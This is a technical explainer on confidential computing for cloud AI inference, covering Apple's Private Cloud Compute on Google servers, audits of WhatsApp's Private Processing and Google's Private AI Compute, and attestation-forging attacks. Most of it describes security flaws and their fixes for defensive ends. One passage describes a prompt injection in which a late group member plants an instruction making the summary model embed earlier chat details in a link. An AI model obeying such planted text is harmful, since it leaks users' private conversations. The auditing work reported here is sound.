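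On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple had built its new models with technology from Google's Gemini family, and that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools, would run on NVIDIA GPUs there. Apple's own servers remain in use. InfoQ (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved.

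The Google version uses Intel TDX to isolate the virtual machines and NVIDIA's confidential mode to protect data on the GPUs, which NVIDIA confirms are Blackwell chips. Google's Titan chip helps verify the physical server's hardware and start-up process, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Titan is a hardware root of trust, a component whose built-in identity is the starting point for checking everything else.

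#### Why Apple also verifies the host

Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks from outside the CVM, including side-channel attacks. TDX does not hide side channels from the host, so Apple counts the host's firmware, operating system and other software as part of the trusted computing base and applies the same transparency rules to them. Apple and Google built an open-source host system for this purpose.

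If this works as described, a Google administrator who installed a monitoring program on the host would change the host's measurement or break the rule against privileged access. TDX would still protect the CVM's memory if someone took over the host by another route. However, researchers have much more software to examine, because the guarantee against side channels now also depends on the host.

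Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented a wider version of this argument at a conference that month. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that he ranked cloud AI systems on four levels. Level 0 relies on company policy. Level 1 adds measured start-up and tamper-resistant logs. Level 2 requires transparency, anonymous credentials and non-targetability, and Level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampering in the hardware supply chain. Apple designed the scale and places its own system at the top, but the scale still shows how many protections a TEE alone does not provide.

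#### A list of machines and two roots of trust

Apple does not control the manufacture of Google's servers as it does its own. To guard against tampering by suppliers, it keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to PCC. The ledger could also help against physical attacks such as TEE.fail, in which someone extracts an attestation key from one machine and uses it to impersonate a trusted one. If every check on a node includes the ledger, a key stolen from a server outside PCC would not be enough to impersonate a PCC node. In its announcement, Apple does not say who makes this check or when, and a ledger cannot reveal tampering with a listed machine after its registration.

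For any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over, Apple bases software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. If these were Intel's hardware and Google's Titan chip, for example, an attacker with a stolen Intel attestation key could forge Intel's evidence but would still need to defeat Titan. Apple has not specified which roots it pairs for which components. The protection is weaker if one attack on a physical server can defeat both of its roots.

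#### Separate parts for input, inference and keys

In the Google version, Apple splits the handling of a request among several isolated parts. This resembles a microservice architecture, although some of the parts run on the same machine.

Incoming network data goes first to a dedicated process with its own restricted view of the system. Exploitable bugs are common in code that parses untrusted data. If an attacker takes over this process with a malformed request, they do not automatically gain access to the inference software or other users' requests. This isolation is weaker than the isolation between CVMs because processes normally share an operating-system kernel, as pods do in dstack.

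The inference software has to serve many users, so it holds more valuable data. Apple limits the exposure by replacing this software after a short time. If it handled two requests a second, an intruder who kept control for a day would see 172,800 requests, but one who lost control after ten minutes would see 1,200. Apple has not published the interval. Replacing the software also does not fix the bug the intruder exploited, so an intruder who can repeat the attack may get back in.

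A separate CVM holds the attested keys and receives no outside input. Someone who takes over the inference software can read requests as they pass through it, but cannot simply copy the private keys and use them elsewhere. This makes it harder to steal keys in the way Gu and colleagues warned about in RA-TLS. The original PCC similarly keeps private keys in the Secure Enclave and uses separate memory areas for the initial processing of requests.

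### Are the promised protections in place?

Apple said in June that the Google version would gradually gain its full set of protections during a summer preview. iOS 27 was out by mid-September, when an outside developer's meeting assistant began offering PCC to its users, according to Scott (2026) in *Hedy AI Brings Apple Private Cloud Compute To Its Meeting Assistant*. As of early December 2026, Apple still does not appear to have announced that the protections are complete.

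Apple said it would update its security guide later in 2026 to cover the Google version, but that update is also hard to find. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a contents list for the guide with chapters on AI agents, media decoding and trust between nodes, but no chapter title mentions Google Cloud. The service last captured the guide successfully on 21 October. A paper published in November cited only the June announcement for its description of the Google system.

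Researchers have had tools for the Apple-silicon version since 2024. For the Google version, Apple promised public tools, all program files and access to live nodes in a research mode, but there is no clear sign that it has released the full set. Until it does, outsiders must rely mostly on Apple's and Google's descriptions of the ledger, the paired roots of trust and the isolated parts.

### What users still have to trust

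A user of either version depends on the relay's operator to keep its records separate from Apple's. A user whose request goes to Google also depends on hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Ernst & Young, an independent auditor, has examined some of Apple's internal procedures for the system that provisions PCC. Its report is included in Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which covers a period that ended on 30 April 2026, before Apple announced the Google version.

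Above all, users have to trust Apple's decisions about which software to approve. Apple's devices accept PCC software only if Apple has signed it, wherever it runs. Google therefore cannot substitute its own program, but Apple could still approve one that misuses data.

Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small model of this problem in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*. Their subject was Apple Reference Image, a service that sends raw photographs to PCC to certify where they came from. In their test, two servers processed the same 27 photographs. Both passed attestation, appeared in the transparency log and returned identical images, but one secretly kept a gradient, the set of numbers used to adjust a model during training.

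The picture could be recovered from the gradient because, in the simple network that Husain and Nguyen used, the gradient for each input weight equals the input multiplied by the gradient for the neuron's bias, which is also stored. If three pixels have the values 3, 5 and 8 and the bias gradient is 0.2, the server stores 0.6, 1.0 and 1.6. Dividing by 0.2 recovers the pixels. The real test recovered a 64-by-64-pixel version of every photograph almost perfectly from about 48 KB of data.

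The experiment did not use Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple trains on users' photographs. They approved the dishonest program themselves. Apple would have to publish such a program, and a researcher might find the hidden function. The phone could not, because it checks only whether Apple has approved and logged the software. Apple also writes the phone software that makes this check, so a user who suspects Apple has to rely on people who examine both the server software and the phone software.

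## WhatsApp's Private Processing and the flaws its auditors found

Before WhatsApp launched Private Processing, a service similar to PCC, two security companies examined it with access to non-public source code. With WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, only the phones in a conversation hold the keys, so the servers of its parent company, Meta, relay messages they cannot read. AI summaries of group chats do not fit this arrangement, because large models usually run on servers, and a server needs the unencrypted text to summarise it.

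In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, which uses confidential computing to summarize WhatsApp messages and offer writing suggestions while hiding the messages from Meta. The feature is optional, and it summarizes messages only when the user asks.

### Three confidential machines for one summary

The service splits each request among three CVMs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP. One, the orchestrator, receives the messages from the phone and sends them to a second, whose language model writes the summary. The orchestrator then sends the summary to the third, where a different model checks that it meets Meta's standards, and returns it to the phone. Each model runs on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) report in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote the summaries. Each model fitted on one GPU, so the system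 did not need the unencrypted links between H100s.

The phone connects to the orchestrator over RA-TLS and checks that Cloudflare, an outside company, has signed the orchestrator's measurement for a public log. The phone relies on the orchestrator to make the same check on the other two CVMs. A relay and anonymous credentials hide the sender, as in PCC.

The orchestrator verifies the CVMs that run the models, but they do not verify the orchestrator, as Bakos Lang and colleagues point out. An attacker inside Meta's network could connect their own program to the summary model's CVM, exploit a bug in the CVM's software and then reconnect the real orchestrator. The orchestrator would send users' messages to the compromised CVM, because its measurement would still match the approved software. The CVM keeps no data from past requests, which makes such an attack harder, but its software still has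 to handle hostile requests safely.

### The two reviews

Meta hired Trail of Bits, which had reviewed PCC before Apple released any code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of six consultants in February 2025. It took 12 engineer-weeks: two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. The consultants could read the source code, run the CVMs and alter the hypervisor underneath them. They assumed the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers.

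They found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing or that it kept the data afterwards. They also found 28 issues and later checked Meta's repairs. The results, as of August 2025, were:

| Outcome | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
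| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

NCC Group, where Bakos Lang and colleagues work, carried out a separate review for Meta in the first half of 2025. The review took 115 person-days and produced 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16.

### Configuration loaded after the measurement

The hardware measured each CVM's software at start-up, but the CVM then loaded more files from a disk that the host supplied. One of these files set environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. The design treated the file as harmless data, but some environment variables make the operating system load extra code into a program. Whoever controlled the host could therefore have used the file to run their own code inside the CVM. The measurement would have stayed the same, and phones would have connected as usual while the added code copied their messages.

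Meta fixed this by making the CVM inspect the file. The CVM now accepts only a fixed list of variable names, and each value can have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. Meta chose this over measuring the file because the file contains details of its internal network that can change quickly. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* gives the general rule that developers should either measure data or treat it as potentially hostile.

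### Hardware tables left out of the measurement

When an operating system starts, it reads tables that describe the machine's hardware. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. They can include small programs that the operating system runs to set up a device.

A malicious host could therefore describe a nonexistent device and attach a program that reads or changes the CVM's memory. The processor would not block this, because the CVM's own operating system would be running the program. Hess and colleagues confirmed in a test that a false table could write to a CVM's memory. The tables were not part of the measurement, so attestation would not have revealed the change.

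Unlike the network settings, the correct tables are known in advance, so Meta could include them in the measurement. A new bootloader checks the tables against an expected hash, which the measurement covers. If a host supplies different tables, the check fails. If it also changes the expected hash, the CVM's measurement changes and phones won't connect.

### Patch levels that the firmware reported about itself

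AMD's security firmware produces and signs the attestation report. Some old versions have flaws that let an attacker take control of the firmware, so phones need to reject processors that still run those versions. WhatsApp checked the patch level in the report, but the firmware fills in that field, so compromised firmware can enter any number.

AMD provides a more reliable source. Each processor derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and the current patch level. Firmware can derive the keys for its own patch level and lower ones, but not higher ones. AMD issues each key a certificate that includes its patch level.

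For example, suppose that phones require level 8 and an attacker has taken over firmware at level 3:

| Firmware | Level in the report | Level in AMD's certificate | Original check | Repaired check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, level 8 | 8 | 8 | Accept | Accept |
| Genuine, level 3 | 3 | 3 | Reject | Reject |
| Compromised, level 3 | 8 | 3 | Accept | Reject |

The original check caught outdated firmware only if nobody had tampered with it. The repaired check requires the two levels to match and to meet the minimum. It compares four version numbers because several parts of the firmware have their own.

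### Attestation reports that an attacker could replay

WhatsApp's attestation reports contained a hash of the CVM's public key, as in the original RA-TLS design, but no random challenge from the phone. An attacker who broke into a CVM once could copy its private key and its attestation report and use them to impersonate the service from an ordinary computer. The CVM created a new key every five minutes, but Bakos Lang and colleagues found that each certificate stayed valid for a year.

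Replay made difficult attacks much more useful. Tampering with a processor's memory or power supply is often unreliable and may draw attention in a working data centre. An attacker using replay needed to succeed only once, in private, and could then intercept requests from many users.

A TLS connection begins with a random number from the phone. Meta now includes that number in the attestation report, so a report from an earlier connection fails the check. Meta also cut the certificates' lifetime to ten minutes. Trail of Bits recommends attesting a value derived from the whole opening exchange, which would tie the report to the connection more closely.

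### Any genuine AMD processor would pass

A valid attestation report showed that AMD had made the processor, but not that Meta owned it. Combined with replay, this let an attacker steal a usable key without access to Meta's servers. They could buy the same kind of processor, run WhatsApp's genuine software on it and break into it. Signing keys that researchers had extracted from AMD processors were also freely available online. AMD's certificates for such keys last seven years, and AMD has no way to revoke the certificate of a single processor.

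An attacker with a stolen key would still have to intercept requests. Phones add a layer of encryption that only Meta's gateway can remove, so an outsider would have to compromise the gateway too. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the problem low risk because it would be difficult to exploit. Hess and colleagues, who were concerned about Meta's own engineers, rated it high risk.

Meta has only partly fixed this flaw. It now records the processors it uses and publishes a hash of each one's certificate in a log that Cloudflare maintains. The log resembles Apple's ledger of Google servers. Outsiders can look for a known stolen key in the log, but they cannot confirm that a listed processor is intact or in Meta's possession. Meta considers the log sufficient protection for now and plans to add cryptographic proof of each host's identity.

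### Images that outsiders cannot rebuild

Cloudflare's signature does not show that a program is safe, so Meta relies on researchers to find anything malicious in the published images. Hess and colleagues call this standard "eventual transparency" because it allows harmful code to run for a while, as long as someone is likely to discover it.

Hess and colleagues doubted that anyone would notice a backdoor in the images. Outsiders could not rebuild the images from source code, and changing a single instruction could be enough to add a backdoor. Meta's internal controls were also weak. For instance, someone compiled the bootloader by hand, and the build fetched it from internal storage. They concluded that one engineer could have hidden malicious code so well that even Meta's other security engineers would probably never have found it.

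Meta has since automated its builds and now tracks the source or hash of every program in an image. It also replaced the software that runs the summary model with the open-source vLLM. These changes make it harder for one employee to act alone, but the images are still not fully reproducible, so Hess and colleagues count the issue as partly fixed. Only reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can inspect the model's weights and its built-in instructions. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest depositing copies with a third party, which would make it possible to prove later exactly what had run.

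### Missing checks and negative testing

The other two high-severity issues, both of which Meta fixed, were missing checks. The CVMs switched on the GPU's confidential mode but did not verify its attestation, so a malicious device could have posed as the GPU and copied the data. Phones also accepted Cloudflare's signature without checking which log it belonged to, so an engineer could have registered a malicious program in a test log that nobody monitored.

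NCC Group found further gaps of this kind:

- **Unneeded network interfaces.** The CVM automatically started any virtual network card that the hypervisor attached. The card had no network address, but malicious code could still have used it to send data out of the CVM. The hypervisor could also have used it to attack the card's driver. Meta now blocks these cards.
- **A check that the server could skip.** The phone verified Cloudflare's signature if the server sent one. If the server sent none, the phone carried on. Phones now refuse the connection.
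- **Approvals that never expired.** An attacker could have kept running an old image with a known flaw, as in the "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Meta added expiry dates. Bakos Lang and colleagues recorded a limit of 90 days in early April 2025, while Hess and colleagues give three weeks for CVM images.

The expiry dates created another problem, because the host controls a CVM's clock and could set it back. The orchestrator therefore compares its own time with the time in the phone's request and uses the later one.

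Trail of Bits argues that negative testing, which checks that a system fails safely when given invalid or malicious inputs, could have caught many of the issues. Ordinary tests, which use valid inputs, would never reveal that the phone also accepts a missing signature. Hess and colleagues ran a negative test by altering a private file so that it no longer matched its registered hash. The program that checked the file reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway.

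NCC Group found a way for people who join a WhatsApp group late to get details from earlier messages. They cannot see those messages themselves, but another member's summary may cover both old and new ones. A newcomer could post a message instructing the model to add a link containing details from the earlier conversation. If the other member tapped the link, those details would go to the newcomer's server. Meta stopped making links in summaries clickable. The attack did not depend on a flaw in the TEE, and attestation could not have prevented it because the approved software would have been running as designed.

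### What Meta left unfixed

Meta gave a reason for each of the eight issues from the Trail of Bits review that it did not fix:

| Remaining issue | Meta's reason |
|---|---|
| Staff could use the region and timing of requests to narrow down who sent them | This becomes difficult once many people use the service, and Meta plans to change how phones fetch credentials |
| The app's own logs might capture sensitive data | Code review and limits on data collection reduce the risk |
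| Other data that Meta collects about users could help to identify them | Meta has seen no evidence that these logs would be enough |
| Someone could record traffic now and decrypt it with a future quantum computer | WhatsApp is working on resistant encryption, and users' anonymity makes the attack unlikely |
| The length of an encrypted answer is visible | A sophisticated attack would reveal very little about unidentified users |
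| The hashes of private files leave out the file names, so someone could make one file serve as another | The private files contain no code that the CVM would run, and access controls add protection |
| The host might learn about a message from memory accesses while the CVM turns text into tokens | Meta will follow the research and continue to harden the system |
| Cloudflare could rewrite the log's history | Cloudflare and Meta would have to collude, and later versions will not depend on trusting one company |

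Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Anonymity is a weak defence against recorded traffic, because a user's internet provider knows whose connection it is recording. Hiding the length of answers would add fairly little data, since the padding method that Bakos Lang and colleagues recommend increases message sizes by about 12% on average. The risk from memory accesses deserves more attention than its "informational" rating suggests, because the later TDXRay attack recovered prompts from encrypted virtual machines.

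Two informational issues are partly fixed. Meta's system software did not yet support some of AMD's optional protections, and Meta kept an older version of an encryption library because the latest one slowed the service down.

NCC Group lists five findings as unfixed, including two that concern the length of answers and the identity of the processors. Meta also accepted the risk that an attacker who broke into a CVM could read its RA-TLS key, because each key is short-lived. The other two findings would help an attacker exploit a bug or alter files inside a CVM. Meta argued that it had reduced both risks by running the main program in a container.

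### Implementation flaws and the TEE model

Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws lay in the implementation and deployment, and that the TEE model itself was sound. The repairs support this view, since AMD's hardware already offered space for a random challenge and a certificate with the true patch level, and Meta fixed six of the eight high-severity issues without new processors.

But the review could not have tested the whole model, because the consultants did not attempt physical attacks and AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware was outside their scope. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that both companies' confidential-computing technologies are fairly new and have imperfect track records.

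It is also hard to separate the implementation from the model. The untrusted host supplies a CVM's disks, network cards and hardware tables, but ordinary operating systems assume they can trust these. Every developer who builds on CVMs has to deal with this mismatch. The processor identity problem likewise comes from AMD's attestation, which does not identify the processor's owner. Trail of Bits expects other TEE deployments to repeat the flaws it found.

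Each of the four repaired flaws described above could have let an attacker read messages while the phone's checks passed. A valid attestation report is therefore weak evidence that a confidential AI service is secure if the service has had no public audit. Meta had already done internal reviews and attack exercises on Private Processing, and outside auditors still found serious problems. A smaller company with a simpler system might make fewer mistakes, but its customers can't tell without a public audit.

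A public audit does not prove that the system is secure either. NCC Group's findings do not include the hardware tables or the unchecked GPU, and Trail of Bits' do not include the network cards or the skipped signature check. Both reviews may have missed other flaws, and Meta was still changing the code at the time. The firms also disagreed about severity. Trail of Bits rated the patch-level flaw high and the lack of expiry dates informational, while NCC Group rated the patch-level flaw low and the lack of expiry dates medium.

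Trail of Bits opens its article by stating that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the full report lists two of the high-severity issues as only partly fixed. Customers therefore learn more from a full audit report, which gives the status of each fix, than from a summary.

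## Google's Private AI Compute

NCC Group also reviewed a similar Google service, Private AI Compute, in 2025. The service lets phones send sensitive data, such as messages, emails and photos, to Gemini models in Google's data centres. Its first uses were Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and the Recorder app, which summarises transcripts. Yagnik (2025) promised in the 11 November announcement, *Private AI Compute*, that nobody but the user could access the data, "not even Google".

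### Four services for one request

The system divides the work among four kinds of server, which Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe in NCC Group's public report. Suppose someone asks the Recorder app to summarise a conversation:

1. The phone encrypts the transcript and sends it through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's network address from Google.
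2. A frontend server receives the request and puts it into the format that the other services use.
3. An orchestration server chooses a machine to run the model.
4. A model server runs Gemini on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips, and returns the summary to the orchestration server.
5. A safety server checks the summary against Google's policies and looks for copyrighted text. The summary then goes back to the phone.

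The frontend, orchestration and safety servers run in TEEs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

### How the services check one another

When one of these servers starts, it generates a key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. It sends the report to Borg Prime, the system that manages every task on Google's network. Borg Prime compares the measurement with Google's internal reference values for approved software. If they match, it signs a time-limited token for the server's public key.

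Before two servers exchange data, each uses ALTS, Google's internal counterpart to TLS, to present its token and prove that it holds the matching private key. Neither server examines the other's attestation report, because Borg Prime has already checked it. The Certificate Distribution Service in C8s has the same role, but it runs in a CVM that the cluster's operator can attest. Users of Private AI Compute have to trust Google to run Borg Prime honestly.

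The phone's check is also indirect. Its software contains a public key for the service, and the private key stays in Google's Keystore. Keystore uses the private key for a frontend server only if that server has a valid token from Borg Prime. According to Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), phones communicate only with servers that can show they control the service's key. This proof of control shows the phone that Google's systems have approved the frontend. In the 2025 design that NCC Group reviewed, the phone did not compare the frontend's measurement with a public log, whereas phones do make that comparison with PCC and WhatsApp.

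### A TPU platform "comparable" to a TEE

Google protects the TPUs with what it calls a hardened platform, or Titanium Intelligence Enclave, introduced with its sixth-generation TPUs. The platform runs only attested software, and administrators cannot open a shell on it. Its attestation starts from Google's Titan chip. Google describes the resulting privacy and security as "comparable to a typical TEE".

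Outsiders can do little to test that comparison. Researchers can buy AMD's processors and attack them in their own laboratories, and AMD vouches for each processor's attestation key. By contrast, Google designs the TPU, owns the data centre, writes the software and decides whether the attestation passes. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lack of public information about such hardware makes independent verification difficult.

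Anderson and colleagues point out that some trust in the chip's maker is unavoidable, because AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than the cryptographic alternatives can handle. Google could still reduce how much users have to trust a single company. When Apple's PCC runs on Google's cloud, Intel and NVIDIA chips process the data, so Google cannot sign the chips' attestation reports itself.

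Google has since moved closer to conventional confidential computing. On 9 November 2026 it announced the TPU 8tx, which protects data and weights in use and is aimed at customers such as banks and health services. Williams (2026) reports in *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* that the chip uses the same silicon as an existing training chip, and that Google claims the protection barely slows it. The host processor is AMD's rather than Google's own Axion, probably because Google's audited confidential software runs only on the x86 processors that Intel and AMD make. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (2026) calls the 8tx Google's first confidential TPU. If that is right, the TPUs that ran Private AI Compute at its launch did not offer confidential computing in the usual sense.

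Outside researchers may also find the hardware easier to obtain. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, wrote that Google had recently begun letting customers install TPUs in their own data centres.

### What NCC Group examined

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) summarizes a review of Private AI Compute on which ten consultants spent 100 person-days. They spent 21 days on the architecture, 20 on the cryptography that connects the services, and 44 on the relay, the transparency log, the frontend's source code and the controls on outgoing data. They spent the remaining 15 on the public report itself.

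NCC Group's review excluded the AMD-based confidential platform and the phone apps. This is a large gap, because several of the worst flaws in WhatsApp's system concerned how its AMD machines started and proved their identity, and NCC Group could not have found similar flaws in Google's system. The TPU platform was part of the architecture review but not of the detailed tests that followed, so neither hardware platform was examined closely.

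NCC Group also had to rely on Google's documentation for evidence that only the frontend, orchestration and model-serving programs handled raw user data, because it could not feasibly confirm this itself. These three programs had permission to contact more than 370 other internal services. NCC Group lightly reviewed the list of services and found few obvious threats to privacy. Google acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore these permissions.

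### Eleven findings

NCC Group reported three medium-risk issues, four low-risk ones and four that it classed as informational:

| Finding | Risk | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Timing could link users to requests | Medium | An insider identifies who sent a question |
| No limit on queued messages | Medium | An attacker exhausts a program's memory |
| No limit on attestation data | Medium | The same |
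| Connection setup lacks a full record | Low | An attacker may be able to interfere with the setup |
| Fragile checks on phones' attested keys | Low | The frontend may accept a phone it should reject |
| Incorrect documentation of some functions | Low | Developers misuse the code |
| Malicious apps could use up a phone's certificate quota | Low | The user loses access |
| Google and a relay operator could cooperate | Informational | They identify who sent a question |
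| Criminals could misuse phone makers' certificates | Informational | Google revokes them and locks out genuine users |
| Phones hold keys that their owners might extract | Informational | Someone evades the usage limits |
| A crash tool displays programs' error output | Informational | Private data leaks if a program prints it |

The report's summary rates the memory-exhaustion problems low, but its table of findings rates them medium. They could interrupt the service but would not expose users' data. Google was working on fixes for both. The report lists all 11 findings only as "reported", so it does not show which fixes worked.

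#### Finding a user by timing

The most serious privacy finding is that an insider who can see when each server was contacted may be able to match a device to its question, despite the system that hides users' identities. As in PCC, a phone gets a blindly signed token from an issuing server, which can identify the device but doesn't see the question. The question goes to a separate inference server without the device's identity.

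If 200 phones contact the issuing server each second and each sends its question within two seconds, any question could have come from about 400 phones. If only one phone makes contact every ten seconds, there will usually be one candidate. Setting up a connection takes four steps, and the timing of each can narrow the choice further. Someone who regularly uploads unusually large documents is also easier to pick out.

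Google replied that the risk was theoretical because the service's many users create enough noise to hide individuals. This defence is reasonable at busy times but weaker for a new feature with few users or for someone with unusual habits. Anderson and colleagues thought exploitation would be difficult but considered timing attacks the most prominent threat to privacy, because a lone insider might attempt one with little chance of being caught. They understood that Google was developing a mitigation.

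Google and a relay operator could identify a user more directly by cooperating. This would break the operator's contract and damage both companies' reputations, so NCC Group thought it would most likely happen through a court order.

#### Weak points in attestation

The phone connects to the frontend through Oak Session, an open-source protocol that combines encryption with attestation. In secure protocols, both ends usually check that they have the same record of all the messages that set up the connection, so that the connection fails if an attacker has altered one. Oak Session's check did not cover all of these messages. NCC Group could not determine whether an attacker could exploit this, and Google was designing a fix.

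NCC Group also noticed a function that checks whether attestation results belong to the current connection. If no attestation had succeeded, the function had nothing to check and reported success. Other code should prevent that situation, so NCC Group recorded it as an observation rather than as one of its 11 findings. WhatsApp's phone app had a similar weakness, and negative testing could have caught both.

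#### Data left behind by a crash

When a program crashes, it can save a copy of its memory for engineers to study, which would include users' data. Google had switched this feature off. NCC Group lacked permission to test this directly, so Google crashed three programs during a screen share to show that none saved its memory, but the crash tool did display their error messages. Google replied that its systems label any work involving user data and remove all variable text from the resulting logs, leaving only fixed phrases that programmers wrote in advance. It acknowledged that a bug could defeat this filter, but said automated tests should catch such a bug.

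### Who could detect a malicious update?

NCC Group concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against a decision by Google as a whole, because Google keeps the reference values and decides when to change them.

In the toy example of measurement, the original software produced the value 81 and the altered software 88. Suppose the altered software is a frontend that secretly copies every request. Borg Prime will not issue it a token while 81 is the only value on the approved list. A single employee would have trouble adding 88, because Google manages Borg Prime and Keystore under separate procedures designed to stop one insider. But if Google itself approved 88, Borg Prime would issue the token, Keystore would decrypt the requests and phones would connect as usual. The relay would still hide users' addresses, but not the contents of their requests.

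At launch, Google published hashes of its server programs in a public ledger before using them. This committed Google to a list of programs, but outsiders could not work out a program's contents from its hash or confirm that the servers ran only the listed programs. Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors it gave internal access could verify whether someone had compromised the system.

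Even those auditors had incomplete instructions. Google's guide did not explain how to confirm that the keys used to approve programs were genuine, so auditors following it would also have accepted an attacker's keys. It was also unclear whether the log covered all the configuration files that affect security. Omitting one can do serious damage, as WhatsApp's unmeasured settings file shows.

A public log gives outsiders more power if phones check it and researchers can study the programs it lists:

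| Event | Internal reference values | Public list of hashes only | Public log checked by phones, with inspectable programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee starts an unapproved program | Google's systems reject it | Google's systems reject it | Google's systems and users' phones reject it |
| Google approves a malicious program but does not list it | Only Google or its chosen auditors could notice | Only Google or its chosen auditors could notice | Phones refuse to connect |
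| Google approves and lists a malicious program | Only Google or its chosen auditors could notice | Outsiders see a new hash but not what the program does | Researchers can find the malicious code, perhaps after it has processed some data |

A log can also reveal the misuse of a stolen signing key. Google makes this argument for its public logs of Android apps, which can expose an unauthorised change even when the file has a correct signature. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that if the hardware's attestation reports are also saved, auditors can check what a service was running on a particular day. In Google's original design, these reports went to Borg Prime and not to the public.

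### What Google opened in 2026

Google promised in 2025 to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, make more of its code and programs available, and pay researchers who found flaws. Its main public step came on 23 September 2026, when it released an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). Google also said devices would be able to verify the software before sending personal data.

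If phones make that check against the public record, Google can no longer secretly approve an unlisted program, which would answer NCC Group's main criticism. Researchers would also need access to the listed programs themselves to detect a malicious one. Apple has promised that access for PCC on Google Cloud, but Google's work for Apple does not let researchers inspect Private AI Compute.

Like Apple, Google writes the phone software that performs the check, but Pixel owners can use its Android logs to confirm that their operating system and Google apps are the versions that Google released to the public. This would make it harder to give one person an app that skips the check.

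Private AI Compute had erased all context at the end of each task. Alongside the September releases, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a plan for persistent memory that would work across a user's devices, which means the system would also have to protect stored context. Each user would have an encrypted database, with the keys held only on their own devices. To answer a request, a TEE would temporarily decrypt the information it needed, add any new context and encrypt the database again. Trail of Bits audited the memory system in September, according to a list of related reviews in its *Google Longfellow* (2025).

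Someone who stole the databases would still need the users' keys to read them. But an attacker who took over the TEE while it was answering a request could see remembered information as well as the new question. Memory also makes anonymity harder to preserve. The 2025 design was meant to prevent Google's servers from telling that two requests came from the same person. With memory, the system has to find the same personal database for each request, so it needs a way to do this without linking all of that person's requests.

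## TEE.fail and Fabricked: two attacks that forge attestation

The phones and key services described so far send prompts and keys to any machine that passes attestation. Two groups of researchers have shown that an unprotected machine can pass. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extracts one of Intel's signing keys using cheap equipment attached to a server's memory. Fabricked, published at USENIX Security 2026, needs no physical access and makes a genuine AMD processor sign a false attestation report.

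### What a stolen attestation key is worth

An attacker who breaks into one CVM and copies the key that protects its users' connections can impersonate that CVM until the key expires. Other CVMs have different keys, so they remain safe.

A stolen attestation key does much more harm. In the toy measurement example, the approved software had the value 81 and the altered software 88. An attacker with an attestation key can run the altered software on an ordinary computer, write a report giving the value as 81, include the verifier's random challenge and sign the result, and the report will pass every check. The attacker can do the same to any service that accepts reports from that make of processor, including services whose servers they have never touched.

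The key can also come from outside the victim's data centre. WhatsApp's auditors warned of this when they found that phones would accept any genuine AMD processor.

To steal a model with a forged report, an attacker also needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to contact the KMS. To steal prompts, the attacker also has to divert users' requests to their own machine. A cloud administrator is well placed to do both.

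### Memory encryption that repeats itself

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key.

As a toy example, suppose a program repeatedly stores 1 for yes or 0 for no at one memory address. The processor encrypts each answer by adding a secret number, 37. A better design also adds 11 for each time the program has written to that address.

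| Write | Answer | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that changes with each write |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 38 | 49 |
| Second | 0 | 37 | 59 |
| Third | 1 | 38 | 71 |
| Fourth | 1 | 38 | 82 |

Someone who taps the memory wiring doesn't know the secret number. With deterministic encryption, they can still see that the first, third and fourth answers match and the second differs. If they also know that the program always starts with a yes, they have read all four answers. In the last column no number repeats, so they have nothing to match. (A real cipher would also hide the regular steps between the numbers.)

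Real processors encrypt memory in larger blocks, which have far too many possible values to list. The leak matters when a program stores one of only a few values that an observer can recognise. Some cryptographic software does this when it signs a message, using each small piece of a secret number to pick an entry from a short table. An observer who can tell which entries it picked can reconstruct the secret number and calculate the signing key from it.

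Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. According to *TEE.fail*, Intel adopted deterministic encryption for servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A processor that changes the ciphertext with every write has to track a changing number for each block, which is harder with so much memory.

TDX's integrity code does not prevent this leak, because the observer only reads the memory and alters nothing.

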